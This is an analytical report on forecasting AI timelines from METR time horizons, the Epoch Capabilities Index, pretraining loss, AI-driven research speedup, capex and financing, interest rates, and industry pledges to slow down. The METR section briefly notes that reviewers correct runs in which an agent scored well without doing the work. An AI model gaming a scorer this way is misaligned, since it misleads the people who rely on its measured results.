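Forecasters track what AI systems can do as well as compute, because models with similar pretraining can differ greatly in ability, as Lorica's comparison of GPT-4o and o3 showed. A single test is seldom useful for long, because models can go from failing almost every question to answering almost all of them correctly within a few years. Forecasters mostly use METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which avoid this problem by putting tasks of very different difficulty on one scale.

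### How METR measures a time horizon

METR judges how hard a task is by how long a skilled person needs to finish it. Most of its tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the result. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent scored well without doing the work, and correct the results.

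METR then fits a curve for the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵝ)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A hypothetical agent with an h of four hours and a β of 1 has a 50% chance of success on a four-hour task, 80% on a one-hour task and 20% on a 16-hour task, so its 80% time horizon is one hour.

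A four-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so an agent with a four-hour horizon doesn't have a 50% chance on every four-hour task. METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

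The people METR times are new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day of a contract. An employee who already knows the code would usually finish sooner, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what that employee does in a day.

### How fast time horizons have grown

METR's first results, published in March 2025, showed that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 the group revised its tasks and added more long ones. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares the trends under the old and new tasks. The last column converts the new doubling times into yearly growth.

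| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17× |

Growth has been faster since 2024 under either set of tasks, but the rate depends on which tasks METR includes. When METR revised the tasks, its estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5, although the models had not changed. The new trend is also based on only eleven record-setting models, and the estimates for the oldest of these come from the earlier tasks.

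The test also has few tasks hard enough for the newest models. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR has timed people on just five of those and estimated the length of the rest. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a measured horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from under three hours to just over twelve. If the horizon doubled every 89 days from then on, it would reach 16 hours in April 2026. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

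In November, METR responded with a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

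A time horizon also leaves out cost, because METR scores each run as pass or fail and doesn't fully specify how much an agent may spend. METR has proposed another measure, the expenditure horizon, the budget at which people become more cost-effective than an AI agent. In a trial, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest. People need very roughly $2,500 of labor for each 1% improvement. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did, but the best agent's expenditure horizon was only about $3,000. An agent that does well on long programming tasks may therefore still add little to a program that people have spent years improving.

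### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Few models have taken every benchmark, so Epoch AI estimates the ability of the models and the difficulty of the tests together. Examiners use similar methods to compare students who took different papers. For a related index of mathematical ability, Epoch AI used the formula

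chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. The ECI gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, and other scores follow from those two.

According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Models without this training have improved by 6 points a year. A gain as large as the one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 takes about 17 months at 14 points a year and more than three years at 6. But the scale has no natural unit, so a rise from 150 to 160 may not be the same gain in ability as a rise from 130 to 140.

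### Tests for acceleration

In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: the ECI, METR's 50% time horizon, Epoch's own mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest was a straight line, and the fastest became infinite on a particular date. They fitted each curve to the earlier results only, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added another result and repeated the test.

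Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration. Overall, two straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Epoch AI used a logarithmic scale for the time horizon, so a straight line on that measure already means exponential growth.

If two straight lines describe the trend, progress changes pace once and then stays steady. A forecaster who extends that steady pace will get later dates than one who assumes that progress keeps accelerating. Epoch AI couldn't rule out continued acceleration, because several continuously accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two lines.

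WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused their training on such conditions. The index also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test for acceleration could easily have missed it.

The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily use reinforcement learning. All three may have accelerated because developers trained AI systems for that kind of task, so the shared trend is weaker evidence of a general speedup than it seems.

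METR's November update included some tasks that depend more on judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two tasks, but Newsroom America notes that choosing a research direction is similarly hard to check, and AI would need that skill to take over AI research.

### What pretraining loss shows

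Pretraining loss depends on the choice of text but not on a choice of tasks. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A model reads the first three words and gives a probability to each possible next word. If it gives "chocolate" a probability of 50%, its loss on that word is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. The pretraining loss, which OpenAI calls log-perplexity, is the average over a whole text.

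OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. The losses below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's announcement. The last column converts each loss into a typical probability for the correct next token.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
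| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | 50% |

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that a model's intelligence comes from this ability to predict text and that other methods mostly harness it. If he is right, Cotra and Denain's finding that the decline has been seven times as fast since February 2026 is important evidence for earlier timelines. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 takes about five months at the new rate, compared with more than three years at the old one.

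Loss and the ECI accelerated at different times. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, although OpenAI released it almost three years later. Over that period, OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from reasoning and other later stages of training. Loss then began to fall quickly in 2026, but the ECI stayed on its existing trend.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much AI progress isn't reflected in lower loss. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its loss and release date, using 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best score for downloadable models rose by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress (95% interval 35% to 75%) didn't depend on lower loss. This result may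 not hold for the leading companies' private models.

#### One-off gains or lasting acceleration

The forum contributor gw thinks OpenAI applied two years of delayed improvements at once, and cites the timing as evidence. Loss began to fall faster in about March 2026, around the time of a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president described as the result of two years of research. GPT-6.2 Astra appears to have followed five or six months later. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs last three or four months, so OpenAI had time for another run or two on a larger scale.

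The delay would explain a sudden drop in loss without any lasting increase in the pace of research, but it doesn't rule out that AI was also speeding up the work. If OpenAI was catching up, the decline should slow in 2027 once the company has used its backlog, but it should continue if research itself has become faster.

Toby Ord was also concerned that OpenAI tested its models on code, since newer models train on more code. Ivanov measured loss separately on code, web pages and other text, and found similar results for each. This is somewhat reassuring, though Ivanov tested other companies' models.

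On 5 December, METR suggested that the measures may disagree because models differ in how well they use additional output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss measures one prediction at a time, but a benchmark score also depends on how much a model gains from writing at length before it answers. If the newest models gain less from this than earlier ones did, their loss could fall faster than before while their scores on the ECI and METR's own index, the MCI, stayed on trend. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

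Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December, and it also falls over time. Kaplan (2026) says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Forecasters can't directly compare the two companies' figures, because loss depends on the test text and how each company splits it into tokens.

### Anthropic's rate of progress

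METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied the company's progress using internal data, including Anthropic's own version of the ECI. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the main finding that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's help with research is probably the large majority of the reason the faster pace continues.

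Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and METR says researchers at both organizations are very uncertain how to weigh it.

#### How much faster researchers would have to work

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked out what the finding would mean for Anthropic's researchers. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the removed evidence.

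If AI speeds up only algorithmic progress and not the growth of training compute, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. For example, if training compute grows 5× a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 10×, algorithms would have to improve about 2.7 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times for this speedup.

Researchers need compute to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labor and experiments matter equally, so a two- to threefold speedup in algorithms requires the square of that in labor, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra's rough guess is that Anthropic's researchers must now be working about ten times as fast as they would without AI.

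Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times, which seems to match the tenfold estimate. But self-reports like these are poor evidence, and METR has urged caution about reports of much smaller speedups. A tenfold speedup is also a large effect to infer from a change in the slope of one index. If AI caused only part of that change, the true speedup could be much lower.

#### Other explanations for the faster pace

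In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, a LessWrong contributor argues that Anthropic may only have caught up with an earlier change at OpenAI. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If large-scale reasoning training had doubled the pace of progress and AI's help with research had then doubled it again, the best models would be improving at four times the original rate, but each company has sped up only once.

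*dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's chart. METR's recent trend is 29 points a year on Anthropic's index, but the post finds that the data also fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, plus growth 1.63 times as fast as before. In its assessment, METR argues against a jump alone, but not against this combination.

The faster pace is fairly well supported, since Anthropic's public ECI scores also show it. The claim that AI caused it is harder to assess. METR saw evidence that its critics haven't seen, so its judgement deserves some weight, but outsiders can't tell whether that evidence rules out late reasoning training as the cause. The cause matters for timelines because a company can catch up only once, whereas help from AI could grow as the models improve. The AI Futures Project relied heavily on METR's finding when it shortened its forecasts in November.

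### Which score corresponds to AGI

A forecaster can't use even a perfectly measured trend to date AGI without knowing what score AGI requires. The table extends the trend from Claude Opus 4.5 at each of METR's three doubling times, using 50% time horizons of one working month, one working year and ten working years as possible thresholds for AGI.

| Required horizon | Doubling every 89 days | Every 131 days | Every 196 days |
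|---|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | Early 2027 | Late 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | Late 2027 | Late 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Ten years (20,000 hours) | Late 2028 | Early 2030 | Early 2032 |

All of these dates are within about five years, so someone who accepts one of these requirements and expects the trend to continue will have a short timeline. The main objection is that a long horizon on METR's tasks might not amount to AGI. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check scores it. It also expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across kinds of valuable work. AGI has to do most cognitive work, so its date depends on the kinds of work where AI is weakest.

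Some forecasters now estimate a new model's time horizon from its ECI score. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared these benchmark-based estimates with data from companies' own work. Naam found that, at 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured on its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's.

A constant gap of that size would delay a forecast by only 15 months at the fastest growth rate and under three years at the slowest, since a factor of 33 is about five doublings. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated one between June and October 2026. If that continues, the dates in the table could be far too early. Four months of data is too little to be sure, but these internal measurements are closer to what forecasters need than another set of self-contained programming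 tasks.

The other measures have the same problem. No ECI score corresponds to AGI, and a higher score shows only that a model does better on the included benchmarks. OpenAI expects major new abilities at a loss of 0.68–0.70, but that range is a judgement based on a few earlier models. After OpenAI published its data, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

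## Investment data and how long spending can grow

Higher spending accounts for most of the growth in training compute, so anyone who extends the compute trend is also predicting that companies will keep raising their budgets. Company accounts and investment plans help test that prediction. Some forecasters also use financial data to infer what investors believe, since investors who expected AI to transform the economy soon should price some assets differently.

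### What companies spend now

The best-documented figure is the capital expenditure, or capex, of the few large companies that own most of the world's cloud data centers. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the spending in the companies' reports and finds that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, and Amazon and Google have said they will spend considerably more in 2027.

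Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* found that capex at these four companies and Oracle has risen about 70% a year since early 2023. Extending that trend gave $770 billion for 2026, and the four companies' plans come close to this even without Oracle. Wall Street analysts were less accurate, with an average forecast for the year of about $485 billion in January that had risen to about $730 billion by July (The Next Web, 2026).

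Some of this money goes to things other than AI, and many other companies also invest in AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that total AI capex will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) gives a similar total, with $581 billion of it in the United States, or 1.8% of American GDP. The Goldman report also says that investment in earlier general-purpose technologies peaked at 2–5% of GDP. If American AI investment keeps growing 70% a year and the economy grows 5% a year before adjusting for inflation, AI investment will reach 5% of GDP in late 2028 and pass 7% in 2029.

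The companies' own businesses are already running short of cash to pay for this spending. Epoch AI used regulatory filings to compare capex with operating cash flow, the cash a company earns before investing. Operating cash flow at the five companies grew only about 23% a year, more slowly than capex, which was on course to overtake it around the third quarter of 2026. In that quarter, capex exceeded operating cash flow at Amazon, Google and Meta. Google and Meta reached that point earlier than Epoch's trend lines implied, though a European fine and a large inventory purchase added to Google's shortfall. Over twelve months, the four companies in Fitzgerald's count still had $62 billion left after capex, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

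To keep raising capital spending this fast, companies will have to spend their reserves, borrow or sell shares. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined whether lenders would provide the money, using Anthropic as a test case. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building program in November 2025, when its revenue was under $9 billion a year, and Epoch traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the program. Most of that debt pays for chips that Anthropic will lease for five years. The chipmaker Broadcom has agreed to cover most of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying. Investors charged 5.75% interest on the largest protected portion and 8.5% on a smaller, unprotected portion that also ranks behind the rest for repayment.

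Epoch concludes that financing probably won't be the first constraint on compute. That seems right for the next year or two. But the guarantees leave much of the risk with Anthropic's suppliers, so a fall in demand for AI would hurt the borrower and its guarantors at the same time.

### How long AI companies can outgrow the chip supply

The companies that train the best models have been taking a growing share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In its illustration, two companies start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share after t years is then

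20% × (4 ÷ 3)ᵗ

The middle column of the table follows this example. The last column assumes that world compute grows more slowly, at 2.5× a year. Epoch AI finds that sales of new AI computing capacity have been growing at that rate.

| Years from start | Share if world compute grows 3× | Share if it grows 2.5× |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 32% |
| 2 | 36% | 51% |
| 3 | 47% | 82% |
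| 4 | 63% | Over 100% |
| 5 | 84% | – |

In Epoch's example, the two companies hold about 80% of the world's AI compute within five years, or within three at the slower rate. After that, their compute can grow hardly any faster than the total supply. Rivals such as Google and Meta also want chips and have signed long contracts for them, so the two companies would probably reach the limit sooner.

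It still looks reasonable to assume that Anthropic's and OpenAI's compute will grow 4× a year. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. A dollar normally buys more computation each year, although rental prices for AI chips rose about 30% in early 2026.

Once the two companies use most of the world's chips, their computing power can grow 4× a year only if the whole industry's does too. Performance per dollar improves about 1.49× a year, so capex would have to rise 4 ÷ 1.49, or about 2.7×, every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $19 trillion in 2030, more than a sixth of everything the world now produces in a year. Epoch argues that such growth would be feasible only if AI had already begun to speed up the economy dramatically.

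### Revenue and the risk of a bubble

AI companies' revenue, usually quoted as a run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year), has grown very quickly. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's run rate rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025. By the end of October 2026, Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

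Anthropic's revenue growth has slowed. Its run rate more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, a pace that could not last because it would multiply revenue about 80-fold in a year. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* that revenue in the third quarter was 45% higher than in the second. At that pace, revenue would grow about 4.4× a year, which is still faster than AI spending is growing.

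#### Reasons to suspect a bubble

AI spending far exceeds AI revenue. *AI Capex Arms Race* says that revenue directly from AI covers about 15% of AI capex. It cites a calculation by David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia that the industry needs $600 billion of revenue a year to justify its infrastructure and was earning $50–100 billion. The second figure is now out of date, because OpenAI and Anthropic alone have a combined annual run rate above $120 billion, but that is still only about a fifth of Cahn's target.

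More customers also mean higher costs, because every answer uses compute. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes this as a structural problem that AI companies will find harder to hide as they sell shares to the public. Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic returned to an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026.

Anthropic has also promised to spend $900.9 billion, nearly all of it on computing capacity, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. This averages over $100 billion a year, more than its revenue run rate in October. If revenue stopped growing now, the company couldn't pay for the compute it has ordered.

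According to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026), Amazon's shares fell 7% after it announced its third-quarter results, partly because investors worried about how much cash it was using.

#### Reasons to think the demand is real

Chip rental prices rose in early 2026, whereas in a glut they would have fallen and chips would have stood idle. Axios reports that Anthropic couldn't get enough servers for its paying customers, who ran into usage limits and outages. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also found that demand for AI output seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Microsoft cut its planned 2026 capex by $5 billion in October, but it did so because suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

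The large cloud companies are also very profitable. Amazon (2026) reported that cloud sales rose 39% in a year, their fastest growth in almost five years, and that its operating margin was a record. But current profits make the boom look somewhat healthier than it is. When a company buys a server, it pays at once but spreads the cost in its accounts over the server's useful life, which Google puts at six years. Much of the 2026 spending will therefore reduce profits in 2027 and later.

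Some of the bad news has little to do with AI. Meta (2026) reported that its operating margin halved to 20%, but Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) notes that its costs included a $9.89 billion legal settlement. Without the settlement, the margin would have been about 35%.

Customers want more AI than companies can now supply, so spending is unlikely to collapse in the next year. It is much less certain that revenue can grow fast enough to pay for what companies plan to build by 2030. Goldman Sachs finds it reassuring that AI investment is within the range of earlier build-outs, but investors in railways and telecoms lost fortunes even though both technologies succeeded. A crash would mainly stop the next, larger round of construction. The existing chips and data centers would remain, and AI developers might be able to rent them cheaply for several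 years.

### What a spending plateau would do to timelines

Analysts already expect spending to level off. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows average forecasts of about $1.1 trillion for the large cloud companies in 2027 and between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion in each year to 2030. Since analysts had to raise their 2026 forecast by half within six months, their figures for 2029 and 2030 are weak evidence that growth will stop by then. But spending can't keep growing at 70% a year for long without a much faster-growing economy, so forecasters need to know what would follow a slowdown.

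| What limits growth | Growth in training compute per year | Time for a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new, so the trend since 2020 continues | 5× | 1.4 years |
| The growth in world chip supply | 2.5× | 2.5 years |
| Flat budgets, with only performance per dollar improving | 1.49× | 5.8 years |

Epoch AI judged in an older report that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030 if developers were willing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars. That is 400 times the compute used for Grok 4. If training compute grows 5× a year, a run that size would come less than four years after Grok 4, in early 2029. If training budgets had stayed at Grok 4's level, reaching that size would take 15 years, until about 2040.

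If capex leveled off, growth in AI compute would slow gradually, because companies would still be adding chips to those they had. Suppose the world's AI compute triples in one year and capex then stays flat. If no chips wear out and performance per dollar keeps improving 1.49× a year, total compute grows 2× in the first year of flat capex, 1.7× in the second and 1.6× in the third. Annual growth takes several years to settle near 1.49×.

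Better algorithms would further reduce the effect of a spending plateau. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, effective compute still grows about 4.5× a year with flat budgets, and a tenfold gain takes 18 months instead of 10. The plateau would matter more if algorithmic gains depend on larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest.

This is why many forecasts put more probability on the next few years than on the years after. A forecaster who doesn't know how much compute AGI needs might give each further tenfold increase in training compute a 10% chance of being enough. While training compute grows 5× a year, it covers about 0.7 of a tenfold increase annually, so the chance of AGI is about 7% a year. With flat budgets, the chance drops to 1.7% a year because developers would scale up training runs much more slowly, even though the forecaster's view of how hard AGI is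 hasn't changed.

By the same reasoning, if spending levels off around 2030 and AI still can't do most cognitive work, a forecaster should spread the remaining probability of AGI over decades. This effect is smaller for someone who expects progress to come mainly from algorithms, and it could disappear if AI takes over AI research before spending levels off.

### Interest rates as a signal of what investors expect

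Stock prices are hard to interpret as forecasts of AGI. Anthropic was reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.5–2 trillion before its planned share sale (The Straits Times, *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO*, 2026). A company with $500 billion in revenue and a 20% profit margin would be worth $2 trillion at 20 times its yearly profit. Investors could therefore pay that price because they expect Anthropic to become a very large software business, without believing that AI will soon do most human work.

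*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) proposes using real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) to forecast AI timelines. People who expect to be much richer in the future have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. Either belief should push real rates up, so the signal doesn't depend on whether investors think advanced AI will go well.

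Economists often describe this with a simple formula:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + γ × growth in consumption + yearly risk of extinction

Here γ measures how quickly an extra dollar becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. With impatience of 1% a year, a γ of 1, consumption growth of 2% a year and no risk of extinction, the real rate is 3%. If everyone knew that consumption would grow 30% a year instead, the real rate would be 31%.

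#### How large the signal should be

Investors are uncertain about transformative AI, which makes the expected effect much smaller. Suppose they see some chance p that explosive growth or extinction will come well before a bond is due in T years. If it does, the repayment will be worth almost nothing to the lender, who will be either enormously rich or dead. A lender should therefore treat p much like a chance that the borrower won't repay, and ask for extra interest of roughly

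−ln(1 − p) ÷ T

For a 30-year bond, a 50% chance adds about 2.3 percentage points a year. A 10% chance adds only 0.35 points, which would be easy to miss because government borrowing, inflation risk and aging populations can all move long-term rates more. The argument can therefore test whether investors are confident in short timelines, but it can't rule out that they see a modest chance of them.

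#### What the rates have shown

In a 2023 post that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They suggested that investors might have good reasons to think transformative AI is unlikely within those decades, or that markets might be badly underestimating how soon it will come.

Those rates predate most of the progress that has led forecasters to shorten their timelines. The lending to Anthropic provides a rough, more recent check. In 2026 investors lent $24 billion at 5.75%, before adjusting for inflation, to be repaid from a five-year lease. That is an ordinary interest rate for corporate debt, and lenders would probably have demanded a far higher one if most investors expected the economy to start growing 30% a year before the loan was repaid. But this is only one deal, and it gives no information about the late 2030s.

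#### Objections

One objection is that growth may not reduce the value of money the way the formula assumes. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) points out that "economic growth" can take different forms. For example, if AI leads to new medicines that add decades of healthy life, people might want money in 2045 more than they do now, and so save for it. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs also have a reason to save, because they may soon have to live on what they own. If enough people save for these reasons, short timelines could raise rates only slightly, or even lower them.

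The risk of extinction may also affect saving less than the formula implies. Someone who sees a 30% chance of catastrophe still sees a 70% chance of needing a pension. In theory that person should save somewhat less, but few people plan their retirement so precisely.

Rates might also be low even if investors believe transformative AI is possible. If they see a small chance of explosive growth and a small chance of long stagnation, the chance of stagnation pushes rates down and can cancel the upward effect of the chance of growth.

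Chow and colleagues' second explanation, that markets are wrong, is also plausible. An investor who expects transformative AI can borrow at today's long-term rates or bet that bond prices will fall. But the bet pays off only when other investors agree, which could take many years, and a bet on extinction never pays. Most professional investors can't risk looking wrong for that long, so few have a reason to correct long-term rates. Analysts have failed to foresee even the current year's AI spending, which is another reason to doubt that investors have worked out what AI will do in twenty years.

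A rise in real interest rates would now also be hard to interpret. According to FactSet (2026), the five large cloud companies increasingly use debt, new shares and leases to pay for their data centers. Borrowing on that scale can push rates up even if lenders expect only a good return from AI.

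## Incentives to build faster or to slow down

Even if companies can afford to build faster, a forecast that extends the growth in compute to 2030 assumes that they will still want to and that no government will stop them. For most of the past decade, forecasters could take both for granted. But in the autumn of 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies began asking for limits on how fast their own companies could build.

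### Why companies keep building

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. It can pay for the compute it has ordered only if its revenue keeps rising, and its customers can switch to a rival with a better model.

A company that slows down alone could quickly lose its place. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the leading American companies within a few months of one another and their usual lead over Chinese models at 6–12 months or less. Two six-week delays would use up a three-month lead. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz) reproduces a letter in which 1,224 employees of these companies described intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support work on the tools needed for a coordinated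 slowdown, but didn't ask for the slowdown itself.

Governments face the same problem. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that the White House supports the race because it doesn't want America to lose its edge over China. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

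AI that speeds up AI research makes a lead more valuable, because the company with the best model can use it to build the next one sooner. If METR is right that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, companies will have the most to gain from staying ahead at the time when slowing down matters most.

Amodei argues that competition can also spread good practice, since rivals copy safety measures that help Anthropic recruit. He admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that a company can set a good example from second place, without giving others a leader to chase.

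### What could slow them down

The main federal measure so far relies on companies' cooperation. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summarizes its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord has no legal force, according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026).

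Stricter rules may follow. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the balance of power in Washington is about to shift and that calls for new restrictions are growing.

Lawsuits make carelessness expensive without banning anything. Amodei wants AI companies to stay liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even when they comply with AI legislation. Mowshowitz agrees but thinks liability isn't enough, partly because a large enough disaster would cost more than any company could pay.

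An accident could change the politics much faster. Nick Reese, a former Department of Homeland Security official, told Huamani and Chan that people don't tolerate airline crashes but do tolerate significant AI failures. Public anger after a disaster could end that tolerance within weeks, and forecasters couldn't predict the change from trends in compute.

### What the companies have proposed

According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace on 12 September 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have since made more specific proposals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wants limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. In *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November, OpenAI's leaders also called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Amodei published his essay the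 same day. The table also draws on two news summaries, AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) and InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026).

| Proposal | What a company would have to do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's common limits | Not go below an agreed loss until researchers can understand and monitor AI well enough | Proposed to the industry |
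| OpenAI's safety principles | Prove its safety measures before building smarter systems | Proposed to the industry |
| Amodei's waiting period | Wait 60–90 days before using a much stronger model to improve later ones | Proposed as law |
| Anthropic's own waiting period | Wait 14 days before doing so | Announced as an experiment |
| Anthropic's training delay | Start pretraining its next model at least six weeks late | In effect until January |

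So far, only Anthropic's two voluntary steps bind anyone, and Anthropic can drop them. The training delay is the clearest case of a company slowing down. Amodei said the delay was mainly meant to improve security and alignment and that no incident had prompted it. Huamani and Chan say OpenAI has postponed its share sale while it works on safety, but that doesn't delay any model.

The waiting periods would have modest effects. If a company finished a stronger model every four months, it could use its newest model for capability research about 88% of the time with a 14-day wait and 25% of the time with a 90-day wait. It could presumably keep using its previous model during the wait, so AI's help with research would lag by up to three months but wouldn't stop.

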